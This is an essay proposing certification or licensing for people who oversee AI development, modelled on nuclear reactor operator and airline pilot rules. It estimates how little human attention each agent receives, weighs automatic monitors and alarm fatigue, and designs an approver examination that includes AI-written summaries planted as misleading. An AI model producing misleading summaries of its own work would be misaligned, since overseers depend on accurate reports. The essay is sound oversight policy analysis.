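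Before the Three Mile Island accident, the senior operator only had to be at the plant or on call, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). The agency published a rule on minimum crews in July 1983. The table in *10 C.F.R. § 50.54 Conditions of licenses* requires two senior operators and two operators per shift for a single running reactor, and five licensed people for two running reactors that share a control room. The NRC also looks for enough licensed staff to fill five shifts, which means at least 20 for a single reactor.

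Companies licensing plants under Part 53 may propose their own minimum crew if an analysis of the operators' work supports it. NRC staff had already agreed that NuScale's new reactor design could do without a separate technical adviser on each shift. They relied on a test of the proposed crew and an analysis of its tasks, among other evidence, and noted that operators would have ample time to call for help. AI developers could use this method more easily than a fixed staffing table, because nobody yet knows how many people a pipeline needs. A developer could propose a number and test whether that many people can do the work.

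Minimum crew requirements help only if licensed operators stay at their posts. The NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995) describes a shift on which trainees sat at the reactor controls, at the controls for the rest of the plant and at the senior operator's desk. Each was supposed to be under a licensed operator's direct supervision. One trainee realised that his supervisor wasn't there, and the senior operator had to page a licensed operator to come back.

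### The captain's authority

A captain's powers are broader. The eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes that pilot "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. Under the airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the captain has full control over the other crew members in flight, even those whose jobs the captain isn't certified to do. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may break the FAA's rules. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that the same pilot is directly responsible if something goes wrong.

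Reactor crews have a narrower emergency power. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, the company running a plant may depart from its licence when the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would clearly provide it. A senior operator (or a generally licensed operator, at plants that have them) must approve the departure first, and an executive's approval is not enough. Plants' own procedures normally let the operator at the controls shut the reactor down without asking a manager.

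On American domestic airline flights, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground share responsibility for releasing the flight. Both hold FAA certificates, and the airline can't properly send the flight if either refuses. A release approver and an evaluation lead could share the decision to release an AI model in the same way.

AI developers can already authorize a reviewer to block a change or a training-run lead to halt a run. But they can also withdraw that authority, or overrule the person who uses it, because no licensing law requires that person's consent.

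### What individuals risk

Licence holders answer personally for how they use their powers. According to the eCFR, reactor operators must obey the NRC's rules, take part in drug and alcohol testing, have a medical examination every two years and report a felony conviction within 30 days. At renewal, the agency considers any violation notices and reprimands on the operator's record. It can also suspend or revoke a licence, and a wilful violation of its rules can be a crime. People without licences, such as employees of a plant's suppliers, also "may be individually subject to NRC enforcement action" for deliberate misconduct.

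The agencies do use these powers. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The following year it fined the owner $1.25 million and more than 30 operators up to $1,000 each. In October 2009 two Northwest Airlines pilots, distracted by their laptops, flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis, their destination. The FAA revoked their licences within a week.

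Punishment can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. American pilots can usually avoid a suspension if they report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run scheme within ten days. AI overseers would need similar protection, since a reviewer who realises a week later that they approved a faulty change is probably the person best placed to limit the damage.

### Why powers affect the value of the examination

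To stop a fault, an overseer has to look at the faulty work, recognise the fault and act in time. If these are independent, then

chance of stopping a fault = share of work examined × chance of recognising the fault × chance of acting in time.

Suppose reviewers examine 10% of changes, recognise 60% of the faults they look at, and manage to block 80% of those they recognise. They stop 4.8% of all faults. If better training and a demanding examination raised their recognition rate to 90%, they would stop 7.2%. If the developer instead gave the original reviewers enough time to examine 20% of changes, they would stop 9.6%.

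An examination mainly affects how well people recognise faults, so it adds little when they see only a small part of the work or can't act on what they find. Thin review is still useful against common faults. With a 4.8% chance of stopping each faulty change, the reviewers would have a 91% chance of stopping at least one of 50 changes with the same fault, which would alert them to the rest. But if a serious fault occurred in only one change, they would miss it about 19 times out of 20, unless they could tell which changes were the riskiest.

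### Seconds of attention per agent

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform. If that is the round-the-clock average, the agents work about five million hours a week (30,000 × 168). If 1,000 overseers each spent 20 hours a week examining this work, each hour of it would get about 14 seconds of human attention. The number of overseers is an assumption, so the table varies it.

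| Overseers | Hours each spends examining work per week | Attention per hour of an agent's work | Agents per overseer on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1.4 seconds | 2,520 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7 seconds | 504 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 14 seconds | 252 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 29 seconds | 126 |
| 3,000 | 40 | 86 seconds | 42 |

If 30,000 is a peak and the average is half that, the times per agent double. A running reactor has at least four licensed people on shift, and an airliner has two pilots. With 1,000 overseers working 20 hours each, an agent gets about a thousandth of the attention a reactor gets and a five-hundredth of what an airliner gets.

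That comparison exaggerates the problem, because one agent is not much like a reactor. A reactor crew is responsible for thousands of valves and pumps and isn't expected to watch each one. Many agents probably do small tasks, and engineers can often undo a bad change. If the whole pipeline is like the plant, 1,000 overseers working 20 hours a week would put an average of 119 people on duty, which is a very large crew. But pumps fail in a few well-known ways, whereas agents write new software that other agents may use. The right ratio is probably somewhere between these extremes, and depends on how much damage an agent can do before anyone notices.

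Reactor crews cope with so much equipment because alarms show them where to look, and AI developers could use automatic monitors for the same purpose. If a monitor flagged one agent-hour in every 1,000, overseers would get about 5,000 alarms a week. Checking them at 20 minutes each would take 1,680 hours, well within the 20,000 available. But overseers would see only what the monitor flagged, and if 1% of the alarms were genuine, they could easily start dismissing alarms without looking properly. Manheim and Homewood list this kind of fatigue, along with boredom and fading skills, among the ways human control fails.

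Some refusals may have to be automatic. Part 53 lets a plant adjust its output to demand only if an operator or an automated system can immediately refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. A developer could similarly have software block certain actions by agents, such as access to outside computers, and let the overseers decide on exceptions.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Twenty hours a week may be a generous assumption for engineers who have other work. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) found that developers at Google averaged 3.2 hours a week reviewing code. At that rate, 1,000 people would spend about two seconds reviewing each hour of an agent's work.

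Reading faster isn't much of a solution. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) analysed 2,500 reviews at Cisco, a maker of network equipment. In 87% of the reviews where reviewers read more than 450 lines of code an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average. Cohen's company sold review software, and people wrote all the code in the study. Still, if 400 lines an hour is a sensible limit, 20,000 hours of review would cover eight million lines a week, or 267 per agent, which an agent can write in minutes.

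Studies of AI-written code have found signs of strain in code review. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (Faros AI, 2025) compared teams using data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but their review times were 91% longer. Faros sells tools for measuring software teams, and teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in other respects. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Hao Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 456,000 changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects. One developer submitted as many changes in three days as in the previous three years. The projects accepted agents' changes less often than people's, so reviewers were evidently not approving everything. Both studies predate the latest agents, whose faults may be rarer and harder to see.

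Manheim and Homewood are more pessimistic. They argue that developers can test AI-written changes to complex software, and sometimes prove them correct, but that overseeing the changes in real time is not meaningful because even a system's developers often don't understand what a change will do. They give no data for this claim, and it seems too strong for small changes to familiar code. Still, their argument is a reason for overseers to spend less time reading individual changes and more time checking the tests and deciding which parts of the software agents may alter.

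### The person who takes the blame

If overseers can examine only a fraction of the work, a certificate could harm its holders. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car designed to crush in a crash. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

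Elish's main examples are the accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. She argues that accounts of both accidents put too much weight on the operators' mistakes and too little on the systems they were working with. The operators were licensed in both cases, so a licence evidently doesn't prevent them from being blamed too much.

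A certificate could make it easier to shift blame. After a failure, a developer could point out that a certified overseer had approved the work, without mentioning how little time the overseer had. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) finds that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies expect, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. He would require an institution to show that its oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Manheim and Homewood similarly want developers to make the case that their oversight is sufficient for the risk, since having a human present doesn't establish this.

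The EU's AI Act tries to prevent empty oversight by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to trained people with sufficient authority. According to Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person who can't overturn a system's output doesn't take the system out of the high-risk class. He notes that a regulator can easily see whether a company has appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person can override the system.

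### The standing to refuse

A licence can give its holder a reason to refuse that an employer has to accept, which is the best reply to Elish. A manager can ask someone else when an unlicensed engineer won't approve a release. If the law required a licence holder's approval, the manager would have to find another licence holder willing to risk their own licence.

Airline pilots can also refuse work when they are not fit to do it. US airlines must take a pilot off duty if the pilot reports being too tired to fly safely. An AI overseer could have a similar right to report that the queue of changes was too long to review properly, and the developer would then have to slow the agents down or bring in more overseers. This would protect overseers from blame more effectively than an examination could, because it would address the shortage of time.

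An overseer's authority to refuse would be weak if the developer could easily replace anyone who used it. NRC rules forbid nuclear plants to punish employees for raising safety concerns, although an employee may find it hard to prove that this was why they lost a job. Overseers should also keep their certificates when they change employers, as airline pilots do, because they would have more to lose by refusing if they lost the certificate along with the job.

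None of this would apply to a voluntary certificate. If a developer could legally carry on without certified overseers, an overseer's refusal would have no more force than any other employee's, and Elish's objection would be largely right. A legal requirement to have certified overseers would help only if it also limited each one's workload, as minimum crew rules do for reactors.

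## How a certificate for AI overseers could be built

The European Union's AI Act is probably the closest thing to a legal standard of competence for people who oversee AI, but its oversight rules cover only high-risk systems in use and don't require anyone to pass an examination. The strictest provision of Article 14, which Langer and colleagues reprint in full, applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Before an organisation acts on an identification, at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must confirm it separately, though the Act doesn't define that competence and allows exceptions for police, migration and border work.

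The rules for systems used in employment, credit and education were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Bauer, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Standards bodies are working on more detailed requirements for human oversight. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available. They add that nobody has settled how often to reassess oversight, or whether to do so after a system update or a change of staff.

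### Certificates that people can already earn

The International Association of Privacy Professionals, which certifies many corporate privacy officers, offers a certificate in AI governance. Candidates answer 100 multiple-choice questions on how AI works, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how an organisation should manage its development and use. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, introduced an AI audit certificate in 2025 for people who already have a recognised audit qualification. Several training companies also certify "lead auditors" for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. These auditors learn to check whether a company has the required processes and follows them.

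All three certificates must test general knowledge because holders take them from one employer to another. Someone who has passed could probably explain what a risk assessment should contain, but might not notice that a particular assessment was wrong. Google Cloud's certificate for machine-learning engineers is a little closer to a type rating, since it tests candidates on one company's commercial tools and expires after two years. But knowing the tools Google sells is different from knowing how a developer builds its own models.

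There are also early efforts to certify or register AI auditors. ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation, certifies auditors to use its own audit criteria. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), the British government planned a code of ethics and a skills framework as steps towards professional certification or registration. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Such a register would help customers avoid dishonest auditors. But auditors visit a company only from time to time, and none of these schemes tests the people who make its daily decisions.

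### Proposals to license the people who build AI

The argument about licensing programmers is much older than modern AI. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers because it thought licensing was premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The American council that writes engineers' licensing examinations still introduced one in software engineering in 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and the council dropped it after April 2019. Most programmers could work legally without the licence, so few had a reason to take the examination.

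The law professor Chinmayi Sharma revived the idea of licensing for AI in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024). She would require AI engineers to hold a licence before building commercial products, and would have the profession write technical standards and discipline its members, as doctors do. Her main argument is that most regulation deals with products companies have already built, whereas licensed engineers could refuse to build a harmful one.

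The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed her article in a blog post, *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024). He saw the appeal of licensing but doubted that it was feasible. One of his readers, Petri Aukia, argued that licensing works in slow-moving fields whose members agree on best practice, but that in a fast-moving field it would mean teaching obsolete skills. Another pointed out that doctors and lawyers work in public view all over the country, while AI engineers are concentrated in a few places and can work in secret, so self-policing would be weaker. A third expected licensing to raise prices and keep outsiders out of the field.

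Other proposals would license companies. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. No well-known proposal would examine and license the people who oversee development inside those companies, although less prominent ones may exist. Sharma's is the closest, but her licence would cover engineers in general and wouldn't test their knowledge of a particular pipeline.

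### How a reactor company can design its own examination

The NRC's usual examination manual is written for large water-cooled reactors with conventional control rooms. Companies that license other designs under Part 53 may need quite different skills from their operators, so in March 2026 the NRC issued guidance on how its staff should judge an examination that a company has designed for its own plant. The guidance doesn't bind the companies, but it is the best available model for AI because it was written on the assumption that nobody has a ready-made list of what the operators must know.

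The first steps resemble those behind the NRC's own catalogues, which were to analyse the job and then keep only what matters for safety. Experts can then rate each task for importance, frequency, difficulty and risk, though other methods are acceptable. If the company uses a cut-off rating, it must explain the choice and list the tasks it left out.

The next step is a test plan that matches each task to a way of testing it. A specialist in training design, workplace psychology or human factors must confirm that each method suits what it is meant to measure. The company must also record the knowledge and skills that no test covers. This requirement is valuable and unusual, since most examining bodies publish only what they test.

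The NRC expects companies to sample the tasks partly at random so that candidates can't predict the questions. But a very safe plant might have only a couple of important tasks, in which case every examination can include them all. Candidates are marked against a fixed standard, not against each other. A pass mark of 80% or more needs no justification because the agency already accepts that mark for existing reactors, but a company that wants a lower one must justify it. The test manual must describe the test's limitations and anything that might make its scores misleading.

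Once the NRC has approved the programme, the company may correct typing errors or update its list of experts by itself, but it needs permission for any change that would weaken the examination's security or consistency. Even adding a task can do harm, because the important items then come up less often. If a paper draws 40 questions from a list of 200 items, each item has a 20% chance of appearing. Adding 100 minor items lowers that chance to 13%.

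The agency's guidance on 18 months' notice of an initial examination would be useless to an AI developer. The agency suggests this period so that it has staff available to review and attend the examination, though it may accept others.

### Operators who don't apply for a licence

Some Part 53 plants can use generally licensed operators, who hold their licences automatically. According to the eCFR, a plant qualifies only if it would meet its safety limits in an accident without anyone acting. Its operators must still be able to shut the reactor down, interpret plant data, direct maintenance staff and notify the authorities in an emergency. The plant must report their names to the NRC every year.

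The rules on testing them are looser as well. The NRC may allow more than the usual 24 months between requalification examinations if the plant can justify the longer interval based on its operators' performance, staff turnover and design changes. Plants may also waive the examination for people who meet criteria in the approved programme.

By the NRC's standard, an AI developer that wanted automatic licences for its overseers would have to show that the pipeline stays safe when they do nothing, and that no likely human mistake could disable the protection. A reactor designer can rely on physics for this, for example by choosing a core whose chain reaction slows as it heats up. An AI developer would probably rely on the monitoring software that already blocks dangerous actions by its agents, but its staff keep changing that software, often with help from the same kinds of agents it monitors.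 Even after thorough testing, the developer could still have a much weaker case than the reactor designer.

The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published in May, would add a separate licensing route, Part 57, for reactors that produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts. The proposal includes a subpart on operator licensing, and an executive order requires a final rule by 23 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, the agency asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation. The newsletter writer genathekernel suggests in *NRC Part 57* that one licensed operator could in theory run a whole fleet remotely. If the NRC allowed that, it would have to decide how many reactors one person can supervise, which is very similar to the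 question of how many agents one overseer can supervise.

The larger proposal, from July 2026, would hardly change operators' licences directly. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* lists 17 measures and the parts of the regulations they would amend, which don't include Part 55, where the main rules on operators' licences are. But one measure would let plants use risk calculations to make more low-risk changes without asking the agency first, and operators would have to learn about those changes. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for comments, and the NRC's chairman expects the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of the year. Part 55 may change separately. The NRC's February slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), gave 22 April as the estimated date for proposing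 a revision.

### An examination for the person who approves a training run

Suppose a developer requires a named person to approve each large training run before it starts. The training-run lead proposes and manages the run. The approver mostly reads documents and questions the people who wrote them, and can refuse the run, attach conditions or withdraw approval later.

Following the NRC's steps, a group of people who had led or reviewed large runs would list the approver's tasks and rate them. The table shows six tasks that might be on the list, with illustrative ratings from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

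| Task | Importance | Frequency | Test | Standard for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out whether the run crosses a legal or company threshold | 5 | 3 | Written calculation | Correct answer, and correct account of what the threshold requires |
| Trace where some training data came from | 4 | 2 | Walkthrough of the developer's own records | Finds the source and notices a missing filter within 45 minutes |
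| Check that staff can halt the run | 5 | 2 | Drill on a small run whose normal stop command fails | Has the run stopped by the backup method before a set deadline |
| Judge the case for starting the run | 5 | 3 | Six files, some with planted defects | At least five correct decisions, with reasons, and no critical defect approved |
| Withdraw approval when circumstances change | 5 | 1 | Simulated run, with an examiner playing the run lead | Suspends approval before the run passes an agreed limit |
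| Predict whether the model will learn something dangerous | 5 | 3 | None | Untested |

The first task shows that some of the job has exact answers. A candidate might read that a developer plans to use 20,000 chips for 60 days, that each chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and that the run will achieve 40% of that speed. The total is

20,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 8.3 × 10^25 operations.

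That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and below the 10^26 threshold in California's law on frontier models. The examiner could then say that the run lead wants another two weeks, which would raise the total to about 1.02 × 10^26. A good candidate should notice that the extension would bring the run under California's law.

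Withdrawing approval is rated as very important but rare, so the job gives approvers almost no practice at it. Halfway through the simulation, the run lead might report that the model has become unexpectedly good at finding security flaws, and that the team wants to give it internet access to save time. The candidate has to recognise that the original approval no longer covers the run. Because the list of critical tasks is short, every examination could include them all, as the NRC allows for very safe plants, as long as the examiners changed the details each time.

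The six files test the main part of the job. Each contains a plan for a run, the risk assessment and the supporting records. Two are sound, two have lesser defects that should still delay approval, and two have critical defects, such as a security review of the wrong computer cluster. Candidates pass if they make at least five correct decisions and approve neither file with a critical defect. Tossing a coin would give a candidate about an 8% chance of passing, and a much lower one if the examiners also asked for reasons. The test would wrongly fail 23% of candidates who judge 90% of files correctly. Allowing a second attempt with new files would cut that to 5%, but would raise the coin-tosser's chance of passing to 15%.

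The written exam needs its own pass mark, because an examiner of AI approvers would have no history to justify the NRC's 80%. Experts could set the mark by estimating how likely a barely competent approver would be to answer each question correctly. If they estimated 90% for 24 questions and 75% for the other 16, the expected score would be 33.6 out of 40, and the pass mark would be 34.

A certificate might last 12 months at most. It should lapse sooner if the pipeline changes enough to count as a new type, or if the holder goes three months without assessing a real run or a practice file. Holders who moved to another developer could keep credit for the general written paper but would have to retake the parts based on the pipeline. The NRC sensibly requires an operator who fails one part to retake that whole part before returning to work. Under the same rule, an approver who misjudged two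 files would have to assess six new ones, and someone else would approve runs in the meantime.

The examination would leave several things untested. One is the prediction in the last row of the table, which nobody could mark because experts have no agreed way to make it. The examination also can't show whether a person would refuse a run that the chief executive badly wanted, or would read a real 300-page file as carefully as a short one in the test. The developer should list these gaps on the certificate, where a board member or regulator would see them.

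The design also assumes that an outside body would approve the programme before use, as the NRC does. No AI regulator has been set up to do this, and examiners would be hard to find.

### False assurance and bad standards

The most serious objection is that people would trust the certificate too much. The harm depends on what they stop doing because of it. Suppose that 70% of candidates are competent, and that the examination passes 90% of those and 30% of the others. Among the people who pass, the competent share is

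(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 87.5%.

Among certified approvers, one in eight is incompetent, compared with three in ten before. But suppose the developer used to require two uncertified approvers to sign, and now accepts one with a certificate. If the two were chosen independently, the chance that nobody competent looked at the run was 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and it has risen to 12.5%. A certificate should therefore be added to existing checks, at least until the developer has evidence that it can replace one. Listing the untested items on the certificate would help a little, although many people who rely on it will never read the list.

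Examinations can also preserve a bad practice, because candidates learn whatever the examiner rewards. Examiners used to mark American pilots on losing as little height as possible when recovering from the approach to a stall. That discouraged pilots from lowering the nose, which is the way to get an aircraft out of a stall. In 2012, three years after the Colgan Air crash, the FAA told airlines to prioritise lowering the nose and to stop marking pilots against a fixed loss of height.

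Aukia's objection is strong because AI developers have had much less time than airlines to find out which of their practices are bad. The design partly addresses it by testing results. A candidate has to find the defect in a file but can use any method that works, so the standard doesn't become obsolete when the best method changes. The task list is more likely to become obsolete, so it should have its own expiry date, perhaps after a year, when the experts would have to rate every task again.

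### Who could pass, and who could afford it

A developer may have only a few people who know enough to approve a large run, and a strict examination could leave it with nobody certified to do so. This seems manageable if the developer trains extra candidates. If it needs three certified approvers and each candidate has an 80% chance of passing, training five people gives a 94% chance of getting at least three, and training six gives 98%. If a company can't find six suitable people to train, that is a worrying sign about its oversight. The objection that certification would create a closed shop is stronger if candidates need a particular degree or a long apprenticeship, as in medicine, and weaker if anyone may take the examination and the examiners don't limit how many pass.

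Large companies can afford the examination more easily than small ones, but how much this matters depends on which runs need a certified approver. At $3 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations on the chips in the earlier example would cost about $100 million. If preparing an examination takes 2,250 hours, as the NRC estimates for reactors, then at $150 an hour it would cost about $340,000, or a third of one per cent of the cost of the run. For a run of 10^24 operations, which would cost about $1 million, the examination would add about a third to the cost. A threshold near 10^26 would exempt small companies, but it would also miss smaller runs that were dangerous for other reasons, such as their training data.

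If large companies supplied most of the experts who wrote the task list, they might describe the job as their own staff do it, and a small company with a simpler pipeline would have to train its people for tasks it didn't have. Letting each developer write its own list, as the NRC does with plants, would mostly avoid this problem but make certificates from different developers harder to compare.

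### Overseers who know the run through AI summaries

An approver in 2026 may never see the raw records of a run. Separate AI systems can summarise the data checks, the code review and the test results, and the approver can fully understand the summaries without knowing whether they are true. An ordinary oral examination might not expose this, because someone who has read a well-written summary can answer most of the questions an examiner would ask.

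The examiners could test for this by including AI-written summaries in all six files and making two of them misleading. One summary might state that the data filter ran on the whole collection, while the log shows that it stopped after 60%. Candidates would have the logs and their normal tools, but would have to decide which claims to check. Afterwards, with the tools switched off, the examiner would ask which parts of the file they had verified and which they had taken on trust. An approver who knows which parts they didn't check is in a much better position than one who believes they checked everything.

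An airline captain relies on a mechanic's signature instead of inspecting the engines, but the mechanic holds an FAA certificate, can lose it, and had no part in writing the captain's other reports. When one copy of an AI model summarizes another copy's work, the summaries may repeat the same mistake several times, and the approver could take the repetition for confirmation. Using a different developer's model for some of the summaries would reduce this risk, although models trained on similar data may share some errors.

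At best, the examination would show that approvers sample a run's records sensibly, since nobody could read them all.

### Voluntary certificate, contract or licence

The same examination could have very different effects depending on who required it.

| | Voluntary certificate | Condition of insurance or contract | Legal licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who requires it | The developer, if anyone | An insurer or customer | The government |
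| Result of using an uncertified approver | Possible embarrassment | Loss of cover, or a breach of contract | A breach of the law |
| Time needed to introduce it | Perhaps a year | One or two years | Probably several years |
| Main weakness | The developer can drop it when it becomes inconvenient | It covers only losses that someone can price and prove | Mistakes in the rules are slow to correct |

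A voluntary certificate would be the easiest to start, but it could end as the software engineering examination did. Developers might still adopt one to reassure customers, or because they expected regulation and wanted to influence it. It would probably be most useful as a trial, since nobody yet knows whether experts could agree on the task list or whether the files would distinguish good approvers from bad ones. Failing a candidate would also have less serious consequences while the certificate has no legal force, so examiners would be under less pressure to pass people.

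Insurers of private aircraft often require pilots to have more experience on an aircraft type than the FAA does, and an owner who lets a less experienced pilot fly may lose coverage. One of Schneier's readers suggested enforcing engineers' qualifications through insurance. However, insurers of AI developers have few past losses to study, whereas aviation insurers can use decades of accidents to decide which qualifications matter. Insurers have also been withdrawing from the risk. Bauer describes exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and a company without coverage has no insurance conditions to meet.

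Customers could write the requirement into contracts instead. Bauer analyses a related arrangement, in which a company backs its claim to have capable human overseers with a promise to pay if the work fails. For the promise to compensate the customer fully on average, the payment has to be at least

value of the work ÷ chance that the customer can prove the failure.

If the customer can prove four failures out of five, the payment has to be 1.25 times the value. The chance of proof falls when the customer checks the work with the same AI model that produced it, because the model tends to miss its own errors. If it misses half of them, the chance drops from 80% to 40%, and the payment has to be 2.5 times the value.

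The company must also be able to afford the payment, and a court must be willing to enforce it. English courts will sometimes enforce a payment larger than the loss if it protects a legitimate interest, but on Bauer's reading American courts generally won't. Such a promise would therefore work poorly with an American developer, and a customer there might do better to make certified overseers a plain condition of the contract. Bauer's analysis is theoretical, and no court that Bauer knows of has recognised human oversight as such a legitimate interest. Contracts also protect only the people who sign them, and a member of the public harmed by a model usually has no contract with its developer.

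Only a legal licence would give the approver an airline captain's standing to refuse, but it would also need the most preparation. Legislators would have to define which runs it covered, create or choose an agency to approve the examinations, and limit how many runs one person could approve. If they copied a flawed examination into law, it might not be changed until after a serious accident, as the stall-recovery example suggests.

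Developers might also move their training to countries that don't require a licence, as another of Schneier's readers objected. Aviation dealt with a similar problem through the Chicago Convention of 1944, under which countries recognise each other's pilot licences if they meet common minimum standards. Airlines had a strong reason to want that agreement because their aircraft have to land in other countries. AI developers can sell access to a model almost anywhere over the internet, so governments would have to create the incentive, for example by refusing to buy models from a developer whose training runs had no licensed approver.
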